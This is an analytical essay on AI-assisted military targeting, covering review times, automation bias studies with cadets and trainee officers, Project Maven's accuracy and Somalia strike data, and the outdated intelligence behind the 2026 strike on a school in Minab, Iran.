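The operator's mistake doesn't show that air defence crews should wait for certainty, because if the object had been a cruise missile, waiting could have killed the people it was aimed at. Emil Michael, the US under secretary of defence for research and engineering, gave senators a more extreme example in May 2026. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he wants a space-based interceptor that could hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. People can't convene a board in that time, so they have to do most of the checking when they design and test the system.

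Speed also matters in attack. A mobile launcher may fire at a town and drive away within minutes, and soldiers under fire may die while a headquarters studies a photograph. Two people familiar with Maven's use against Iran told the Washington Post, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that the faster pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for stronger controls, but its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) acknowledges a serious case for autonomy in military systems, partly because AI processes information faster than any human team.

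Two further arguments for speed apply even to buildings. First, fast processing can leave more time for judgement. Stanley recalls that analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, which is a poor use of people who could be working out what a compound is for. Second, a slow process makes intelligence older. If a target takes three weeks to go from photograph to attack, the photograph is at least three weeks old when the missile arrives, while a three-hour process can use one taken the same morning.

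These are good arguments for processing information quickly, but weaker ones for shortening the final check, especially when the target is a building that will still be there later and poses no immediate threat. The opening day of a war is a harder case, because planners want to hit many sites before the enemy can react. But they usually know the date in advance, so they can check the target list before then.

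It is also unclear how much the pace achieved. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July, Cooper had told Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. But Iran might have done more damage in a slower campaign, and nobody can measure that.

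### Minimum review times and limits on tempo

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutions, including Feldstein, and none representing the armed forces. Feldstein later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence, but he gave no number. The warning is plausible, but measured review times would be much stronger evidence, and no armed force has published any for this war.

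In a letter on the annual defence bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch called on states to keep the speed and scale of military systems within their users' cognitive capacities. Neither proposal specifies how many minutes operators would need.

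A minimum review time would prevent a longer target list from shortening each review. If each of the 1,000 targets in the first example required an hour, the headquarters would need 28 reviewers instead of ten, or would have to cut its list to 360. The rule has the advantage of making this tradeoff easy to see, because a commander who wants a longer list has to ask for more reviewers. But it doesn't guarantee an hour of checking, since a tired officer can leave the folder open without reading it. The rule would work better if it also listed what the reviewer must do, such as finding the date of the last observation and recording an independent judgement of what the building is.

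Limiting the tempo reduces the backlog. If a cell that can check ten targets an hour accepts no more than eight, the average time from arrival to the end of the check is half an hour, and reviewers have less reason to hurry. But they will have nothing to review about a fifth of the time, and someone will eventually propose cutting their number. The headquarters must also decide which targets to turn away when more than eight arrive in an hour.

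The harm from waiting depends on the target. Suppose that half of all mobile launchers leave within 20 minutes, with an equal chance of leaving each minute. An extra ten minutes of checking would then let about 29% of those still in place escape, and some of those would fire again. Waiting ten more minutes to strike a warehouse would do almost no harm. A single minimum checking time for every target therefore makes little sense. The minimum could be long for buildings on a prepared list and short for mobile launchers, with none for incoming missiles.

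A headquarters needs to know how many errors the longer check catches to set these times sensibly. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because armed forces then can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. Assessing strikes takes analysts away from reviewing new targets, which is hard for a staff that is already behind.

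Commanders will also use any emergency exception for targets that aren't emergencies, as happened with the declaration of "troops in contact" at Kunduz. A commander who skips the minimum checking time could be required to write one sentence recording who was in danger and how soon, which a reviewer could later compare with the video.

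## How far people follow or reject the machine's advice

An operator with plenty of time to check a recommendation may still accept it without reading it, or may study it and reject it even though it is correct. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, more than the machine's accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice more than that accuracy warrants.

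Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by attacking a civilian lorry that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example by overlooking an ambulance at the edge of the picture.

| What the software does | The operator goes along with it | The operator doesn't |
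| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives right advice | Correct use | Rejection of good advice, perhaps from algorithm aversion |
| Gives wrong advice | Error of commission | Correct rejection |
| Raises no alert when it should | Error of omission | The operator notices unaided |

Errors of omission are harder to catch because no wrong statement appears on the screen for anyone to question. For instance, Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence had a reason to assume that any unflagged entry was current.

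A single mistake doesn't prove bias. If software is right 99% of the time and the operator can't check it, following it is reasonable, even though the operator will be wrong in 1 case out of 100. Bias is easier to recognise when the operator ignored contrary evidence they could plainly see.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues give two reasons why people rely on machines too much. One is that people tend to solve problems with as little mental effort as they can. The other is "moral buffering", in which an operator who defers to a system can share the blame for a bad outcome with the system and whoever bought it. Kahn and colleagues note that people also tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may make errors of omission easier to accept.

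### Why people check an accurate system less

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 50 recommendations and finds nothing wrong learns that checking is a waste of time. The errors that an accurate aid does make are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things, as Wolfe's volunteers were when they searched images for tools.

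Wolfe's results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong. A reviewer who misses 16% of the errors lets 16 through. If better software gets only 1% wrong, the same reviewer might miss 30% of the errors, but that is only three out of ten. The staff would act on far fewer wrong recommendations even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them, so more automation bias doesn't have to mean more wrong decisions.

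The danger comes when the software's accuracy falls but the reviewer's habits stay the same. If the unit moves to new terrain where 30% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who still misses 30% of the errors lets through 90 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer would soon notice if the software labelled trees as tanks, but might see nothing odd in the pictures if it labelled schools as barracks.

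### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries and at West Point

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people respond to such advice in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults, published in 2024. They used representative samples in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and surveyed city dwellers in China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

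Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. They had three clues: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice images with immediate feedback, they classified ten more, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. The first five of these ten were easier than the last five, in which one clue could be completely hidden.

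After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. In one of the nine experimental conditions, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them and moved on without advice.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. An "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than one still in testing. Participants could not have known this.

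Across the full public sample, people were especially likely to change their answer when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Horowitz and Kahn also found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident, and their confidence becomes more accurate as they learn more. Very few people in the public sample knew much about AI, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering the survey's quiz questions on it correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

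For a fairer comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues picked out the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice images classified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (easier images) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong (easier images) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
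| Coded as averse to the AI's right advice (easier images) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The switching rates of 23% and 14% come from the paper's tables. Kahn and colleagues give 11.6% and 6.5% in the text and don't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

The main result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The estimates in the fourth row are uncertain, but their 95% ranges (15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets) don't overlap.

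One possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for practice scores in their statistical model. But a score based on five images is a crude measure of skill, so the explanation remains possible.

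The claim that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice is doubtful, because the aversion figures may include cases where the participant and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues say this analysis covers only images where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the totals, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what one would expect for all the easier images with AI advice. If the totals do include all of these, a participant who was right at first, and whom the AI then agreed with, counts as averse for not changing the answer. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, this would account for roughly 200 of their 229 supposed cases of aversion.

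Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. By the lower set of figures, cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% of those from advisers still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. Favoring the well-tested advisers was sensible given what the researchers had told the cadets, but the description was unrelated to the advisers' real accuracy, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can sway cadets. An operator who has only a vendor's word that a system is well tested is in the same position.

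The cadets were volunteers, and about 45% of those invited completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade. They took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. The public sample had taken part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and included many people who were not American. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

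### Australian trainee officers with a rifle sight

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied a situation closer to a decision to use force. In August and September 2024, they showed short video clips to trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon from 500 metres away. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainee aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

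Some clips had text labels like those of a real image-recognition system, half of them right and half wrong, while other clips had no labels. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels did not significantly affect how often they decided correctly. The researchers thought the people and objects might have been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

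The object the person carried mattered much more. The camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees apparently took it for a weapon. When the person wore military clothing and the label on the screen was wrong, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% if the person had a rifle and only 32% if the person had the camera. In the blurred clips, the chance with the camera was 20%. Correct labels did not significantly help, although they are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

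Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that, in the clear clips, trainees decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. The percentages make more sense if 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were correct, which would mean that they were too quick to fire.

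Labels may have an effect even though the study found no significant one. In the second round, 27 people made 12 decisions each, or about 108 for each kind of label, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The trainees themselves reported a negative influence from 45.2% of the wrong labels in the blurred clips, compared with 34.2% in the clear ones.

Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The researchers present this as evidence that trust is fragile, but it was also a good decision, since half the labels were wrong. They suggest making the labels right 80% of the time in future experiments. This would be a better test, because neither the Australian trainees nor the West Point cadets experienced the long run of right answers that seems to make people stop checking.

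Other research on military personnel has mostly studied their opinions. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how to use and supervise it. People who give cautious answers in a survey may behave differently when they use an AI system.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting a machine's advice can be as harmful as following it. Their example is the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

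If that is accurate, it is the reverse of what happened in 2003, when Patriot crews acted on their system's wrong classifications. But a machine can be "correct" either by displaying the word "airliner" or by displaying an accurate height, speed and IFF code from which a trained person should work out that the aircraft is an airliner. A crew that overrules the word has rejected the machine's advice, whereas one that misreads the numbers has made a mistake with data and may believe it is following the machine.

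It also matters who saw the screen, because a captain who hears a wrong report from a sailor never gets the chance to accept or reject the machine's output. An investigator would have to compare the recorded data with what the crew said aloud and what the captain heard before calling the case algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe the case in one sentence and don't distinguish between a captain who rejected the machine's output and one who heard a wrong report, so the case is weak evidence that operators distrust good machines. The distinction also matters in practice, because lessons about trusting Aegis would not help a crew that had misread its display.

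### What calibrated reliance requires

Calibrated reliance means following advice as much as its accuracy under current conditions justifies. The operator therefore has to know how accurate both the software and people are at the task.

Figures for Maven that emerged from the Pentagon in 2024 show why both are necessary. According to them, the software recognises objects correctly about 60% of the time, and human analysts 84%. Suppose the only possible answers are "tank" and "not a tank", and the analyst's errors are independent of the software's. The two will then disagree on about 43% of images, and the analyst will be right in 78% of those cases. An analyst who gives way to the software in every disagreement will be wrong on about 40% of images instead of 16%.

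If the software then improves to 95% accuracy while the analyst stays as good as before, they disagree about only 19% of the images, and the software is right in 78% of those cases. The analyst should therefore usually accept its answer when they disagree. An analyst who learned to distrust the early version would need to be told about the improvement and believe it.

Averages can also mislead, because a system's accuracy can fall far when its surroundings change. The 2024 reports put Maven's accuracy below 30% in poor conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven* that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures are too old to be used to judge the Maven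 of 2026.

Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) gives an example from the American raid in October 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

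If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was about who was in it, so more accurate vehicle detection would not have helped.

An operator may have evidence that the software lacks, like the pilot who notices children's bicycles, and so may be right to overrule it even if it is usually more accurate. A unit can find out how good such judgements are by recording each disagreement, the reason for it and, if anyone later finds out, whether the operator or the software was right.

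### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Laboratory tests and accuracy scores can't show whether a tool makes strikes safer. Shabibi tried to find out for Somalia, where, according to Manson, US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. His analysis, which Airwars published in November 2026 in partnership with The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces:

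| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. The change in the last row could easily be due to chance, because it compares about nine strikes out of 64 with a little over 30 out of 153.

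The rules for strikes changed during the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who led US special operations forces in Africa when the rules changed, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Under President Obama, forces could mostly target only members of the armed group al-Shabaab who threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive allowed them to kill anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. According to Bot Mutiny, lower-level officers could also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

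Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths even without software. The causes are even harder to separate because about nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Maven's purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, so it might also have increased total deaths even if it made each strike slightly safer, and accuracy figures would not show that increase.

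Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, which makes its role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish. His firmest conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures don't show that Maven increased harm, either. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny mentions no data supporting this and includes no response from the Pentagon.

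### What training has changed

Governments expect a lot from training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, under which they should train personnel well enough to understand these systems and reduce the risk of automation bias.

The West Point experiment is encouraging but doesn't show that AI training works. All cadets learn about working with AI, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But West Point selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. In their statistical model, participants' background in AI made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice. The difference between cadets and the public could come from the cadets' AI courses, their other military training or the kind of person who applies.

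Training can also make operators worse at judging when to trust a system. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software, and a course that teaches only suspicion could make operators reject good warnings. The Australian trainees' reaction to the first wrong label suggests it would be more useful to teach operators what mistakes a system typically makes and how often. They would then be less likely to be surprised by one and dismiss everything that follows.

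Software design may matter as much as the course. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, who found that the best remedies prompt users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A better test of training would randomly assign some soldiers to a course and then give everyone the same, mostly accurate aid. Such a test would take a lot of participants' time because wrong advice has to be rare. Researchers would need about 220 wrong recommendations in each group to reliably detect that a course halves the rate at which people follow wrong advice, from 18% to 9%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, each group would need about 4,400 recommendations in total, or 44 people working through 100 each. Armed forces could collect that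 much data during ordinary exercises. They could also measure errors of omission by including images in which the aid misses a target.

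## The strike on the school in Minab

US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. According to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

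Other counts differ. Airwars (2026) identified victims by name and built family trees to connect siblings and parents. It recorded at least 157 deaths and 95 injuries from at least two missiles, which also hit a pharmacy next door. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* (2026) notes that in April the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, and that UN investigators later cited these figures. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gives the Iranian state media toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. A July Associated Press report, archived by Airwars, mentions only "at least one" missile.

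The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its report. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to wait until after the elections at the earliest. On 22 November, almost three weeks after the vote, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) said there was still no official explanation of the causes. There was no sign of the report in early December.

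Most of what is known about the decisions comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the Washington Post and the New York Times. Some officials may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the articles may not be independent confirmation. The evidence about the building is better because anyone can buy the satellite images.

### An entry that was probably right once

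Images from 2013 show the school site and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

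The target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which may well have been accurate when the entry was written. CNN's sources said in July that much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets, including the data on this base, was more than ten years old (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

The 2018 image was more informative than the 2016 one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 95% sure the building is military. If the fence and the new entrance are three times as common at buildings that have changed to civilian use, seeing them lowers that probability to 86%. If play markings are 50 times as common at civilian buildings, seeing those as well lowers it to 11%. An analyst who had only the 2016 image could reasonably have left the entry alone, but leaving it unchanged after seeing the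 2018 image is hard to excuse.

It is less clear how the database described the school building. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that unnamed people had told the Washington Post the building itself was on a US target list. According to Newser's summary of the Post's reporting, staff had categorised it as a factory and had possibly confused it with a nearby arms depot. The officials Bloomberg cited mentioned only that it was classified as a Guard facility. These accounts could all be true, since the Guard could have owned a factory, but each mistake would have needed a different check to catch it. A recent photograph would have shown that a description was out of date. To catch a mix-up between two buildings, like the CIA officer's in Belgrade, a colleague would have had to locate the depot from scratch.

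Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, is one of the few people to have discussed the site on the record. In May he said that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). That helps explain why planners were interested in the area, but not why they aimed at a building with its own wall and gate.

### The note from 2019

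At least one American analyst noticed the changes. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst logged the 2019 note about them in a system that was not connected to MIDB. Noticing the changes was the difficult part, since probably nobody had asked about them, but the entry still had to be corrected.

The wording of the note isn't public. A note that mentioned new walls would have given planners a reason to look again, and one that included the word "school" should have stopped the attack. Staff who knew about the other system could have searched it for the site's coordinates. Doing this by hand is quick for one target but tedious for a thousand.

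CNN's sources also said that a surveillance tool had picked up changes at the compound, but that the finding reached neither the main database nor the people making decisions. They may have been describing the 2019 note. If they meant something else, American intelligence learned of the changes twice and failed both times to correct the entry.

### What analysts updated before the war

Shortly before the war, analysts tried to update the target records but didn't finish. They reportedly started with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left many fixed sites, including the school, largely unverified.

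This order is reasonable because a launcher can move overnight, while most buildings keep the same use for years. But a record that nobody has checked for ten years is more likely to be out of date than a recent one. At the 2% annual rate of change assumed earlier for illustration, about 18% of ten-year-old entries would be wrong. A list with 500 such entries would include about 90 sites that had changed use, though most of those would probably not be schools.

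The order also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. A missile aimed at a launcher's old position will often hit empty ground, but one aimed at a building the army has left may hit people who have since moved in. Analysts short of time could have taken the oldest entries for buildings in towns and looked at one recent image of each.

### A first-day recommendation

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

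How Maven ranked the targets isn't public. If it ranked them by how well their recorded function suited the plan, a school recorded as a naval facility would have scored as well as a real naval facility. The software could have worked as designed and still ranked the school near the top.

In earlier wars, staff spent hours drawing up proposed target lists and comparing them with an operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said that before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Those hours were not meant for checking whether each building's entry was still accurate, but an officer who reads a list slowly has some chance of stopping to ask how old an entry is.

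Some Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to flag stale intelligence for them, but Palantir does not accept responsibility for finding such deficiencies. The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users' understanding of what such tools do often comes to differ from what the contract says.

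Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, some of them former senior officers, but their job is to keep the software running, not to review intelligence. A unit can find out what its software flags, without reading the contract, by loading a few entries it knows are outdated and seeing whether a warning appears.

### The warnings that commanders set aside

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings and that senior commanders bypassed them, details that Bloomberg's account doesn't include. The warnings indicated that the intelligence on the Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN's report as quoted by Common Dreams. A senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list, according to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of the same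 report. If so, there should be a record of who approved this one. Two of the sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists.

If this is accurate, software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe something more like an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of an alert in Maven as reassurance. Both could have happened. CNN's sources didn't name the platform, and if it is separate from Maven, a commander may have dismissed the alert before the site reached the Maven users. They would then have seen an entry without a warning, and couldn't have told from it whether a warning had been dismissed or never raised. This is only a guess, but it suggests a simple fix. A dismissed warning could stay on the screen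 with the name of the officer who dismissed it.

The commanders knew that the information was old, but not that there was a school. A warning that applied to much of the list also didn't help them identify the dangerous entry. But checking the flagged targets might not have taken long. If, for example, 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried the warning, ten analysts on 12-hour shifts could have re-vetted them all in five days, spending an hour on each. Spending five minutes on each, to look at the newest available image, would have taken them five hours. Five minutes should be enough to spot a football pitch and painted walls, though that is easier to say when one knows which image to look at.

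Officials told Bloomberg that the White House demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. A delay might have lost the attackers the element of surprise and given Iran time to launch missiles from the base. But commanders could have struck the base on the first day and left out any building they hadn't verified.

### The reviews that followed

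The New York Times (2026), quoting people briefed on the preliminary findings, reports that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Measuring coordinates normally involves looking at an image of the building, so whoever measured these could have noticed the playground in a recent image. Bloomberg reports that investigators listed outdated imagery among the causes, which suggests that the staff were using old images.

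The lawyers and the commanders who approved the target could have asked for the date of the newest image. It is not publicly known whether any of them did. The crew that launched the Tomahawks could check the coordinates against the order but could not see the school. Israel has said that it neither conducted nor vetted the strike.

The estimate of civilian casualties may have depended on the same entry. If staff believed the building was military, they had no reason to expect a few hundred children inside it on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open. All of these reviews could therefore fail together, and another reviewer using the same folder would have added little.

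### One person instead of ten

The Pentagon had teams that might have used different information. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration had built up these teams to prevent civilian harm. They mapped the civilians around a target, assessed who was likely to be there and developed less risky ways to attack. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine.

Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets in three days, going from ten reviewers to one cuts the review time per target from about 22 minutes to about two.

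The cuts are only part of the explanation, because the officials also cited a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Restoring the posts would not be enough by itself, since a larger team would catch no more errors if nobody consulted it.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions about the site. A review would probably have had a better chance of doing so than the other checks, because someone who maps civilian life in a town looks for schools and clinics rather than starting from a list of military facilities, and this school operated openly. But a reviewer who accepted the target's label and studied only the neighbouring streets could also have missed it.

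### What the Pentagon did afterwards

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Within a week, staff had completed the first two phases of a battle damage assessment, which establish basic facts such as whether the weapons hit the intended target. In the last phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July, according to three unnamed sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

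A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that last phase and that the two could not happen at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disagreed. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the official said the delay since then was due to the need to trace failures that went back years and involved many people.

That is a plausible reason for a long final report. But Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although US forces were still attacking Iran. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* recounts that an American strike on 1 September killed five civilians at and near a wedding in Kuhestak, about 50 kilometres south of Minab. There is no public evidence that old intelligence contributed to those deaths. Still, a warning about outdated entries would clearly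 have been useful to commanders planning such strikes, and the Pentagon could have sent them one without deciding who was at fault in Minab.

President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, but one of CNN's sources said military officials knew within days. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days wouldn't start as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

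### How much AI had to do with it

There is a good case that people and old data were to blame. The false entry is older than Maven, whose first models went into use in 2017, if CNN's sources are right about the entry's age. People failed to connect the databases, left the entry uncorrected and, according to CNN's sources, overrode the warnings. Outdated databases also contributed to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy, which involved no AI.

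One can also argue that AI would probably have caught the error if someone had used it to check the target. Software can compare a thousand target entries with recent images overnight, and it might notice a playground at a supposed naval facility. After the strike, Palantir added re-checking functions to Maven that are meant to flag inaccuracies human reviewers may have missed, and one anonymous person claims the functions have already caught some anomalies.

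That makes the argument more plausible but doesn't prove it. The engineers already knew which mistake to look for when they built these functions, and no published test shows how many errors the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise. The functions would also have needed a recent image or access to the 2019 note. And if commanders were willing to bypass a warning about old intelligence, they might also have bypassed one about a possible school, although "possible school" is much harder to dismiss than "ten years old".

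The officials involved in the inquiry blame the old data, but they also say that some staff relied too heavily on Maven, which contributed to the error along with the rushed schedule and the staffing cuts. This is compatible with Palantir's statement that its software was not at fault, because a tool can work properly while its users check less than they would have without it. Maven also saved many hours of list-making, enough time for many five-minute checks of old buildings, but headquarters apparently didn't use the time for that.

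Palantir and Pentagon officials each have an interest in their own version. Palantir sells Maven, and the officials may prefer to put some of the blame on a contractor's product. Satellite images and reports from several news organisations are strong evidence that the entry was outdated. The claims about bypassed warnings and reliance on Maven each depend on a few anonymous sources.

The systems' logs could settle much of this if they record who opened the Minab entry, for how long and which alerts appeared. If reviewers opened the entry, saw how old the intelligence was and went ahead, reliance on Maven explains little. If nobody opened it after Maven recommended the site, the officials are probably right that people had left the checking to the software.

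## What a commander must verify, and who is responsible

Whether anyone opened the Minab entry before the attack also matters legally. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

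This rule requires a commander to make every feasible check, so one who does that and still hits a school hasn't broken it. A commander who checks nothing arguably has, even if the strike happens to hit a barracks. Because the rule also covers planners, a staff officer who puts a building on a target list can't leave all the checking to the person who signs it.

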